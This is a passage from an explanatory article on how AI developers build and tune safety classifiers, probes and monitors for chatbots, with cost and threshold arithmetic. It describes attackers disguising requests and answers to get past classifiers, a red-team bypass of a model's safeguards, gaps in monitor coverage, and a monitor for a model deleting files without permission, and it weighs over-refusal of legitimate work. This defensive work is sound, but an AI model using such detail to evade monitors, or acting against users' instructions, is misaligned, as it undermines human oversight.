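Better human labels help with borderline cases, though perhaps not by much. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) presents a set of prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, with new human labels. The annotators agreed moderately, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers trained the same model on the same prompts, average F1 was 0.800 with labels from an existing dataset and 0.811 with the new ones.

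Some disagreements come from gaps in the instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists texts on which language models acting as labellers disagreed, including safe responses to unsafe prompts, responses that sound like refusals but then help, and unsafe requests presented as hypothetical. A policy could settle many of these cases by stating whether the label applies to the prompt, the response or both, and how to label partial refusals.

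### Finding the first unsafe token

Anthropic's output classifier applies the same label to every token. For the version of Qwen3Guard that checks responses during generation, the Qwen team instead tries to find the token at which a response becomes unsafe.

To find where a response becomes unsafe, the team cuts it off after each token and has several language models continue it in different ways. If the full-response version of Qwen3Guard judges at least 85% of the continuations to be unsafe or controversial, the team marks that token as a possible starting point. A continuation can turn harmful even when the fragment was safe, so another model judges whether the fragment alone is already unsafe. The team picks the first token that both tests flag. It labels all earlier tokens safe and gives that token and all later ones the label of the whole response.

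This scheme would handle the bookshelf instructions better, because the shared opening is now labelled "safe" in both responses. But the labels depend on how other models classify the text and are hard to check by hand. The Qwen team found that people often disagreed about which token was the first unsafe one, so it asked its human testers to identify only the first unsafe sentence.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that labelling individual tokens is too expensive and too subjective, and that classifiers trained on such labels learn to react to isolated keywords. They had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses. The largest Qwen3Guard streaming model and another classifier trained on token labels both tended to intervene before the unsafe content began. This fits the keyword explanation but doesn't prove it, since a classifier that correctly predicts that a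 response will become unsafe would also intervene early. Fang and colleagues are also promoting their own method, which needs no token labels.

### What synthetic examples miss

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes prompts written by language models as cleaner and more uniform than real ones, which makes a classifier look more accurate in tests than in use. Its developers try to correct this by imitating the style of real collections of text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* likewise suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

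Synthetic training messages that don't resemble real ones are probably a bigger problem for self-harm than for weapons. Someone who wants a usable answer about chemistry has to name a substance or describe a process, even if in disguise. A person thinking about suicide may never mention it. They might ask how to find a new home for a dog, with the warning sign in something they wrote a week earlier. A language model asked for "a message from a suicidal user" is more likely to write a clear statement of despair in complete sentences, so a classifier trained on such messages may miss the indirect ones.

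Translation has a similar weakness. The Qwen team translated its material into 15 more languages, but translated text doesn't contain the slang that people in those countries use. On real Polish prompts, 78% of the texts that the small version of Bielik Guard flagged were harmful, compared with 32% for an existing Polish classifier of the same size trained partly on translated datasets. Some of this gap may come from differences in categories and thresholds. The test also favoured Bielik Guard, whose training data included prompts from Polish users. Even so, a few thousand real examples seem to have helped a great deal.

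### Why real examples are hard to get

Only 796 of the texts in the Polish dataset concern self-harm. A chatbot company will have many more relevant conversations, but the people in them were looking for help, not volunteering as research subjects. Removing names doesn't necessarily make such a conversation anonymous, because the details that reveal the danger, such as a divorce, an illness or a lost job, can also identify the person. European data protection law specially protects health information, so a company needs particular legal grounds to keep and reuse it. A company that deletes conversations quickly to protect privacy also loses the longer histories in which the risk becomes visible.

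These conversations are also hard to label. The labeller usually doesn't know what happened afterwards, so the label is a guess about the user's state of mind. A clinician could guess better than a volunteer, but costs far more per conversation.

Labelling can also harm the people who do it. In late 2021, OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled passages about suicide, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children for a safety filter. Sama ended the contracts early, and in 2023 TIME magazine reported that workers felt mentally scarred. Using language models as labellers spares people much of this exposure, but someone still has to read enough of the material to check the models' labels.

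Because possessing images of child sexual abuse is usually a crime, a developer can't simply build a collection, copy it to a training cluster and send samples to contractors. It generally has to work through organisations legally allowed to handle such images. Many countries also ban artificial versions, so generating them doesn't avoid the problem.

A developer could use a helpful-only model to generate many training examples of sexual text about children, but the developer would then hold a large and possibly illegal store of that text, along with a model that will produce more on request. The classifier could instead be trained on sexual text about adults and innocent text about children, but neither set contains the combination it has to recognise.

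## Checking a response while it is being generated

If a classifier can judge only complete replies, the developer has two bad options, as Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React*. The product can withhold the reply until the check is finished, but the user then sees nothing while the reply is generated, which takes eight seconds for 400 tokens at 50 tokens a second. Or it can stream the reply, showing the words as they are generated, and risk displaying harmful text before the classifier has checked it. Streaming safely therefore requires a classifier that can judge unfinished text.

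### How often to check

A guard model can run after every token, at intervals, or only at the end of the response. Checking every token gives the earliest warning, but many of the fragments end mid-thought. Checking at the end gives the guard model the full context but is too late to stop the generation.

*SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking the response after each sentence. While the chatbot writes the next sentence, the guard model judges the text up to the end of the last one. The user sees only sentences that have passed, so the displayed text is slightly behind what the chatbot has written.

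The streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks every token and saves computation by processing each one only once. The full-response version has to start again from the beginning at each check. If it checked a 400-token reply every 32 tokens, it would process about 2,900 tokens in total, compared with 400 for the streaming version.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming version has two small classification layers, or heads, attached to the end of a language model. One labels the user's prompt, which goes to the chatbot and the guard model at the same time. The other gives each token of the reply a category and one of Qwen3Guard's three severity labels. The guard model flags a reply only when two consecutive tokens get a bad label, so a single odd token can't stop it.

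The Qwen team tested the guard model's timing on 813 replies in which people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. In 86.0% of them, the first flagged token fell within that sentence. The model's reasoning, which some products also display, was harder to check because it is long and loosely structured. In 66.8% of replies that included reasoning, the guard model caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens. Checking partial text is also less accurate overall, scoring on average about two points out of 100 lower than the full-response version.

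### Already harmful, or about to be

The Qwen team trains its streaming model to find the point at which a reply has become unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues train theirs, StreamGuard, to forecast whether a reply will become unsafe. They give the example of a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". The fragment contains nothing dangerous yet, so a model trained to find the first unsafe token may let it pass, while a forecasting model should give it a high score.

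To produce the training targets, the researchers cut a reply off partway and have four language models write four continuations each. Another guard model scores the 16 completed replies for harm, from 0 to 1, and the target is the average:

target = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

If 12 continuations are harmful and score 1, and four are harmless and score 0, the target is the average, 0.75. An opening that usually leads to harmless continuations gets a low target, even if the original reply was harmful. This method doesn't require anyone to identify the first unsafe token.

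Of the same 813 replies, the largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9% entirely. The largest Qwen3Guard streaming model, in strict mode, flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. The two models wrongly flagged almost the same share of harmless replies with alarming vocabulary (4.5% and 4.6%), so StreamGuard's better results don't come simply from flagging more readily.

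Kavumba and colleagues mention a serious limitation of the test in a footnote. In 91% of the replies, the first sentence is already unsafe. The results therefore provide little evidence about replies that begin harmlessly and turn harmful several paragraphs later, where checking during generation ought to matter most.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Even a well-timed check can fail if the classifier reads a reply without its prompt, and attackers can exploit this. Anthropic found that some attackers got past its earlier classifiers by having the model disguise its answer in terms that only the prompt explained. Others disguised the request, and those attacks often became detectable only after the model started to answer.

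The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* first checks the prompt alone. As the model generates its reply, the classifier checks the text so far together with the prompt after each batch of tokens. The system stores the computation from earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

The exchange classifier is the existing prompt classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, with replies added to its input. It takes more compute than the previous system because that system used an even smaller model to read replies.

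### A cheap check before an expensive one

The researchers reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and sends suspicious cases to a costlier one. In their version, the screening classifier costs about a third as much to run as the full classifier, which they built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The screen passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the full classifier on one exchange costs 1, the average cost per exchange is:

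0.333 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.433

The screen accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total.

By this arithmetic, the cascade should reduce compute 2.3-fold compared with running the full classifier on everything. The measured reduction compared with the earlier exchange classifier was 5.4-fold, but the updated full classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of 1.8, less than newer models and better engineering did.

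The screen can be oversensitive because a flag only sends the exchange to the full classifier. Users would not tolerate a classifier that refused 10% of all requests, but they don't notice when one sends 10% of them for a second check. Misses are more serious because the full classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the screen passes. The researchers therefore set the screen's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

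The screen makes up 77% of the cost, so even a free second step would save only another 23%. The researchers had to replace the screen to make the system much cheaper.

### A probe inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers as it processes a token. Normally the system discards them once they have served their purpose. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations instead of the text. Anthropic's is linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

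zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the activations at token t from all the layers, joined into one list. Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The sum zₜ, called a logit, can be any number, and the function σ turns it into a probability. A logit of −2 becomes 0.12, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.95. The activations at each token depend on all the text before it, including the prompt, so the probe scores the whole exchange so far without processing the text separately.

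A probe also takes little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

#### Averaging over 16 tokens

Logits can jump on a single token for no good reason, so during training the researchers average each one with the 15 before it:

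z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one outlier has a logit of 20. The outlier alone would look almost certainly harmful, but the average logit across all 16 tokens is about −0.6, which corresponds to a 0.35 probability of harm.

Averaging delays detection slightly. If a reply turns harmful and its logits jump from −2 to 3 and stay there, a 16-token average becomes positive only at the seventh harmful token. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best in the researchers' tests, and much longer ones made the probe worse. In live use, they replace the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because the system then needs to store only one number between tokens.

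#### A loss that concentrates on the highest scores

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates the problem of the innocent opening that appears in both harmful and harmless replies. The probe's loss handles it by weighting the tokens unequally:

loss = sum over t of wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all positions)

The label y and the penalty BCE are the same as in the output classifier's loss. The weights come from the softmax formula and add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal they are. At a very low temperature, only the highest-scoring position counts, and at a very high one, all positions count equally. The researchers used a temperature of 1.

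If three positions have averaged logits of −2, −2 and 3, their exponentials are 0.135, 0.135 and 20.09, which add up to 20.36. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. The table compares the resulting loss with the loss under equal weights.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 1.10 | 3.01 |

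If the exchange is harmful, the probe correctly gives the opening low scores and the harmful part a high one. Equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the low scores on the opening, while the softmax weights hardly penalise it for them. If the exchange is harmless, the single high score would have been enough to interrupt the reply in a live product, and the softmax weights almost triple the penalty for it.

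The probe can't reduce its loss by classifying everything as harmless. If all three logits were −2 in a harmful exchange, each position would get a weight of one third and the loss would be 2.13.

Averaging and softmax weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. The combination outperformed the cumulative-maximum loss that Anthropic had used for its first output classifier. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe stopped more attacks than the separate screening classifier and nearly as many as the full classifier. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so letting it block replies without a second check would have interfered with legitimate scientific work.

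### Combining the probe and the classifier

In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange during generation. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The classifier can reverse the probe's result only if its own logit is far enough from 0. Suppose the system blocks replies with a final score above 0 and the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2. If the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the reply continues. If the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the reply.

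The cascade described above discarded the screen's score once the full classifier took over. Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On attack data, their scores agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers, even though all had learned from similar examples. The researchers chose the best weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to measure it, which slightly overstates how well the combinations work. But weighting the probe and the classifier equally worked almost as well, so the choice of weights can't explain much of the gain.

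*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. "Relative compute" is the computing power each one needs, with the previous generation set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
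| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, partly because the probe passes on only 5.5% of traffic for further checking. Anthropic estimates that running the system on Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to the computing power required, compared with 23.7% for its original classifiers. The final system also had the lowest rate of serious failures of the four systems when testers tried to break them.

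The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The announced 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is measured against the system in the January 2025 paper. The researchers' own version of that two-classifier design refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses more than the two that came before it, the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the cascade (0.036%), though differences in traffic may explain gaps this small. The final system's figure covers December 2025, when it ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", scoring real traffic without acting on it.

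The paper defines the 0.05% figure as the share of all queries that were refused, whereas Anthropic's announcement describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper's definition would include any real attacks that were refused, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is probably somewhat lower.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage screens by topic. According to OpenAI, the safeguards for the GPT-5.6 models use a fast classifier to pick out messages about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A safety reasoner then determines which part of OpenAI's list of threats a reply falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk replies.

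A topic is probably easier to recognise than an attack. The topic classifier also doesn't depend on what the policy allows within a topic, so OpenAI can change the detailed policy without retraining the classifier. But even ordinary biology homework should in principle go to the second step, which uses more compute, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to pass on only suspicious exchanges. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of traffic that its topic classifiers pass on, so it is hard to compare how much compute the two designs use.

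With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, its name for probes, to the two larger models, Sol and Terra, but not to the smallest, Luna. Some help determine what the topic classifiers pass on. Others, which OpenAI reserves for higher-risk uses, trigger the pause for a separate check when they detect patterns suggesting that the model is about to write something harmful.

The pause partly solves the problem of streaming. The system holds a suspicious reply until a check is finished and shows all other replies at full speed. The pause works only if the activation classifier flags a reply before the harmful words reach the screen, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often it does.

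In cybersecurity, checking the reply seems to matter more than checking the prompt. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test cases, the GPT-5.6 system caught 74.9% of harmful cybersecurity prompts, 79.8% of harmful replies and 80.6% overall. If "overall" again means that at least one check caught the case, the prompt check added less than one percentage point to the reply check's result. In biology, it added about five percentage points.

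OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. For Astra, it also added a monitor to detect when the model itself acts against the user's instructions, for example by deleting files without permission. This monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as well as the conversation. It runs alongside the model without pausing it, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes.

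Coverage also depends on how a developer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply the new monitor in one of its older programming interfaces, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation, because nothing links one request to the next. Anthropic's researchers had a related problem during development, when bugs in the surrounding software sometimes let attacks through.

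### Google's probes

Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. It covers only probes that check prompts, and the researchers leave checking the model's replies to future work.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it immediately if the score is above the upper one. A language model decides only the cases in between. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can clear an exchange on its own but can't block one. Google's design saves money by skipping the language model for both low and high scores, but it relies on the probe being right at those extremes.

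In Google's tests, a cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers also report that a cascade can do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, presumably by sending it even fewer prompts.

The main difficulty was long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over a whole document can miss one harmful paragraph in a hundred pages, because the harmless text dilutes the signal. Kramár and colleagues had more success with probes that use the highest score anywhere in the text. One of their best designs averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Anthropic's 16-token average works similarly, since one high average anywhere in a reply triggers the second check. The two companies seem to have settled on similar designs,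 which is some evidence that short windows are a sound choice.

### Where probes can't be used

A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, and any company that releases a new model has to do the same. A developer who uses someone else's model through an API usually gets only text, so they can't run a probe. Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard cost more to run than a probe, but they can check text from any model.

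A probe also has its policy built in. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that applies one fixed cybersecurity policy to one model. Its developers hope to build probes that accept a written policy at run time, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. They say extending probes to biological weapons will require suitable training data, clear policies and separate tests. The same presumably applies to self-harm, hate speech and sexual content. The probes in these papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google target weapons or cyberattacks, so their results may not carry over to harms that depend more on tone, audience or a user's state of mind.

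### What happens after a flag

| Action | What the system does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Blocks the request before the model writes anything | A notice and no answer |
| Stop | Ends the reply partway through | The text already shown, then nothing more |
| Pause | Holds the text back while another check decides | A delay, then the rest of the reply or a block |
| Fallback | Sends the request to a less capable model | An answer from the other model |

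Stopping a response can't undo what the user has already read or copied. Pausing is less disruptive, since a false positive only makes the user wait briefly. With Astra's additional monitor, a pause can last longer. OpenAI may ask users of ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex to review what the model was doing before it continues, but a task running through the programming interface stops. OpenAI warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

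Fallback is another way to reduce the harm from false positives. The pharmacology student whose question set off Claude Fable's biology classifier still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic can therefore set its classifiers to flag more broadly than it could if every flag meant a refusal. According to Anthropic, blocked biology and chemistry requests currently go to Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Opus 4.8.

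Users can turn automatic switching off. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable again or send it to a less capable model. For developers using Claude through its API, automatic switching is off until they set it up. Without it, a blocked request returns a response marked as successful, with a separate field giving the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only for errors could treat a blocked reply as a finished one.

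If Anthropic stops a reply midway, the customer still pays for the prompt and the text generated so far. The customer also pays if a biology classifier blocks the request before the model writes anything, but not if the block at that stage is for cybersecurity. Anthropic introduced the charge for biology blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Someone testing thousands of variations of a forbidden question pays for every blocked attempt. A scientist whose innocent question is blocked also pays, though Anthropic limits the charge to the kinds of request where its false positive rates are lowest.

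Falling back to a weaker model suits harms that depend on the model's ability. A weaker model is less likely to solve a hard problem in weapons design, so its answer is less dangerous. But it is still capable of writing hate speech or sexual content about children, so for those the system has to refuse or stop. Neither refusing nor stopping is a good response to someone who has just said they want to die, and a reply that breaks off mid-sentence could make things worse.

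## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed harm

A developer should set the threshold according to what happens after a flag. A needless ban, which takes away a user's account, is worse than a needless fallback, which gives the user a weaker answer. A classifier can therefore be accurate enough to trigger fallbacks but make far too many mistakes to trigger bans.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but flags more harmless ones. Suppose a product handles 10 million exchanges and 100 of them are harmful. The table shows what the same classifier might do at three thresholds.

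| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.005% | 20 | 500 | 13.8% |
| Medium | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

At the medium threshold, the classifier flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95/5,095, or about 1.9%. Precision is this low even though the classifier handles 99.95% of harmless exchanges correctly, because the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is only 1 in 100,000. The false-positive rate of 0.05% is realistic, since the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of production queries.

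Each step down the table adds more false positives per additional harmful exchange caught. Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 15 more harmful exchanges and adds 4,500 false positives, or 300 per additional catch. Lowering it from medium to low catches only four more and adds 45,000 false positives, or 11,250 per additional catch.

### The expected-cost rule

Whether 300 false positives is a fair price for one catch depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless exchange and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

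flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false positive and a miss are equally bad, the developer should flag anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the developer should flag anything with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance (about 0.1%) of being harmful. In that case, the developer in the example should move from the high threshold to the medium one, because 300 false positives are less bad than one miss, but not to the low one, because 11,250 are worse.

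The rule requires a true probability, but a classifier's score usually isn't one, because harmful material makes up a far larger share of training data than of real traffic. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and the classifier gives an exchange a score of 0.99. In the training data, that score means the odds are 99 to 1 that the exchange is harmful. In the illustrative product, harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so the same score means odds of roughly 99 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.1%. A developer who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive should therefore set the score threshold at about 0.99, not 0.001.

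The costs are harder to estimate than the probability. C_FN is the cost of missing one harmful exchange, so for a biology question it should be the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that this particular answer makes the difference. That chance is tiny for most harmful questions. Anthropic justified blocking almost all biology queries at the launch of Claude Fable 5 by saying that misuse could be catastrophic. The rule supports blocking nearly everything if C_FN is close to infinite, but the severity of an attack alone doesn't make it so. C_FP can also be more than an annoyance if the blocked user was working on a treatment. Nobody can estimate either cost reliably, so the rule is most useful for working out what a developer's threshold implies about their relative size. A company that accepts 11,250 false positives to catch one more harmful exchange is acting as if a miss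 were at least 11,250 times as bad as a false positive.

How much harm a miss can do also depends on which model is answering. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 doesn't switch to a fallback model on biology questions because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 and has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, so a toxicologist who upgrades from Opus 5 may have more questions flagged.

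### When the same error rate becomes intolerable

In a second hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1 million users, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at risk of suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that the same share of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 1,350 of the people at risk and miss 150. It would also flag 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. Its precision would be 1,350/11,335, or about 12%.

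A 12% chance that a flagged user is at risk is more than enough to justify showing a helpline notice. Someone who doesn't need the notice can ignore it. If failing to show it to a person at risk is 50 times as bad as showing it needlessly, showing it does less expected harm whenever the chance exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

Calling the police is different because officers arriving at the home of someone in no danger could frighten them, reveal a private conversation to their family or, at worst, lead to someone getting hurt. If a needless visit is half as bad as failing to send help, the chance that the person is in danger must be at least one in three to justify a call, and 12% falls well short. Acting on every flag would send police to nearly 10,000 people who didn't need them. A company that contacts anyone outside the conversation therefore needs much stronger evidence than a single flag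 from this classifier.

Banning users after one flag raises the same problem. If the 5,000 harmless exchanges flagged in the first example came from 5,000 different people, the policy would remove all of them in order to remove at most 95 others. Waiting for a second flag may not protect some harmless users, because mistakes aren't random. A virologist who asks about viruses every day may get a false flag every day, and repeated flags would make that user look more suspicious. If mistakes were random, waiting would help a lot, because someone with 100 harmless exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag but only about a 0.12% chance of two or more.

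Base rates are low for the other harms too. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that, of every 100,000 replies, about 70 would break its rules on sexual content, 20 those on mental health and 8.6 those on harassment. The estimates are for the model without classifiers, and OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. But if the harassment figure is roughly right, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision below 1%.

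### Calibrating on ordinary conversations

Developers can choose a threshold without estimating how harmful each kind of error is by deciding how many ordinary conversations they are willing to interrupt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes setting thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With 100,000 conversations, a developer would run the classifier on all of them, rank them by their highest score and set the threshold just below the score of the 100th. Hardly any WildChat conversations involve weapons, so nearly all the refusals are false positives.

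A comparison of two classifiers is fair when both refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. The one that stops more attacks is then better at telling attacks from ordinary conversations. If their refusal rates differ, the one that stops more attacks might just flag more of everything.

The sample used to set the threshold has to be large. With only 10,000 conversations, a 0.1% rate depends on ten of them, and another sample could easily give a noticeably different threshold. The sample also has to resemble the product's own traffic. Anthropic's researchers calibrated both their two-classifier system and their first exchange classifier to 0.1% on WildChat, but both refused a smaller share of queries in production. The share could be larger than 0.1% in a product used mainly by chemists.

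A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose 1% of a product's conversations are with biologists, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of those and 0.05% of the rest. The overall rate is about 0.1%, but a biologist's conversation is 100 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as anyone else's.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to Opus 4.8. Both statements can be true because most sessions involve neither subject. Clinicians were probably among the users affected, since Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier partly to let Fable help with lab results, symptoms and clinical tasks.

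Calibrating on general conversations can't show how often a classifier will wrongly flag specialists' questions, and may not show which of two classifiers is worse for them. The researchers calibrated their probe and their separate classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. A developer who wants to know the false-positive rate for biologists or nurses has to collect their questions and measure it on those alone.

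### The safety margin

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than it gave any earlier model. This margin is the range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, so a cybersecurity request had to look very clearly safe to get an answer.

Weighing the two kinds of error by their severity can justify a margin of this kind. If missing a harmful request is more than 49 times as bad as blocking an innocent one, it is better to block a request that has only a 2% chance of being harmful.

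After relaunching Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
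| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some will get blocked by mistake |

Most of the margin lies in the low-risk category, but some extends into the benign one. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and whether they have permission. Even a better classifier couldn't determine either from the request.

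A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a dangerous request normally scores 0.9 and an attacker's rewording lowers the score to 0.4. The reworded request gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. A weak jailbreak may therefore unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do much harm.

Anthropic argues that this is what happened when Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June. Their method led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but comparing Fable with other models is a reasonable way to test whether it had provided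 anything they could not.

The US government still imposed export controls on the model, which led Anthropic to suspend it for all users for more than two weeks. When a block fails, outsiders can't easily tell whether the blocked material was dangerous or was blocked only as a safety margin. A company that blocks a lot of harmless material should therefore expect some harmless failures to look serious.

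When a developer narrows the margin by allowing more uses, false positives can fall without the classifier becoming more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (2026), the newer model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic now allows Fable to look for software flaws.

OpenAI has also moved towards stricter blocking. It says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. "Potentially harmful" can include a lot of innocent work, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from catching more attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction and lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

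### Different thresholds for different users

A single threshold applies equally to a vaccine laboratory and a day-old anonymous account. Separate thresholds would probably reduce expected harm, because the same question is less likely to be malicious when it comes from the laboratory, and refusing the laboratory probably does more damage. But the company first has to find out who is asking, which creates new errors and requires more personal information.

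#### Age prediction

OpenAI applies stricter limits on sexual content and gore to ChatGPT users under 18. It estimates age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and the age they gave. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the under-18 settings.

Minors are much more common among users than would-be poisoners, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the flags here. Suppose 100,000 of 1 million users are under 18, and the system identifies 90% of them but also misclassifies 5% of adults. It would apply the teenage settings to 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, a precision of 67%. The remaining 10,000 minors would get the adult settings. OpenAI could reduce that number by lowering the threshold, but then more adults would have to prove their age.

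An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can correct the error by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. A false positive is therefore a minor problem for someone who doesn't mind being identified, but a more serious one for an adult who talks to ChatGPT about sexuality or past abuse and wants to keep those conversations separate from their legal name. Identity documents can also leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age-related appeals. Age prediction also reduces every user's privacy, because it analyses the habits even of those who never ask for anything restricted.

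Anthropic has required users of its consumer apps to be adults, so an adult wrongly judged to be a minor could lose their account. Since July 8, 2026, its privacy policy has allowed it to ask Free, Pro and Max users to confirm their age or identity in certain circumstances, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. Separate terms cover business customers.

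#### Stricter settings for higher-risk accounts

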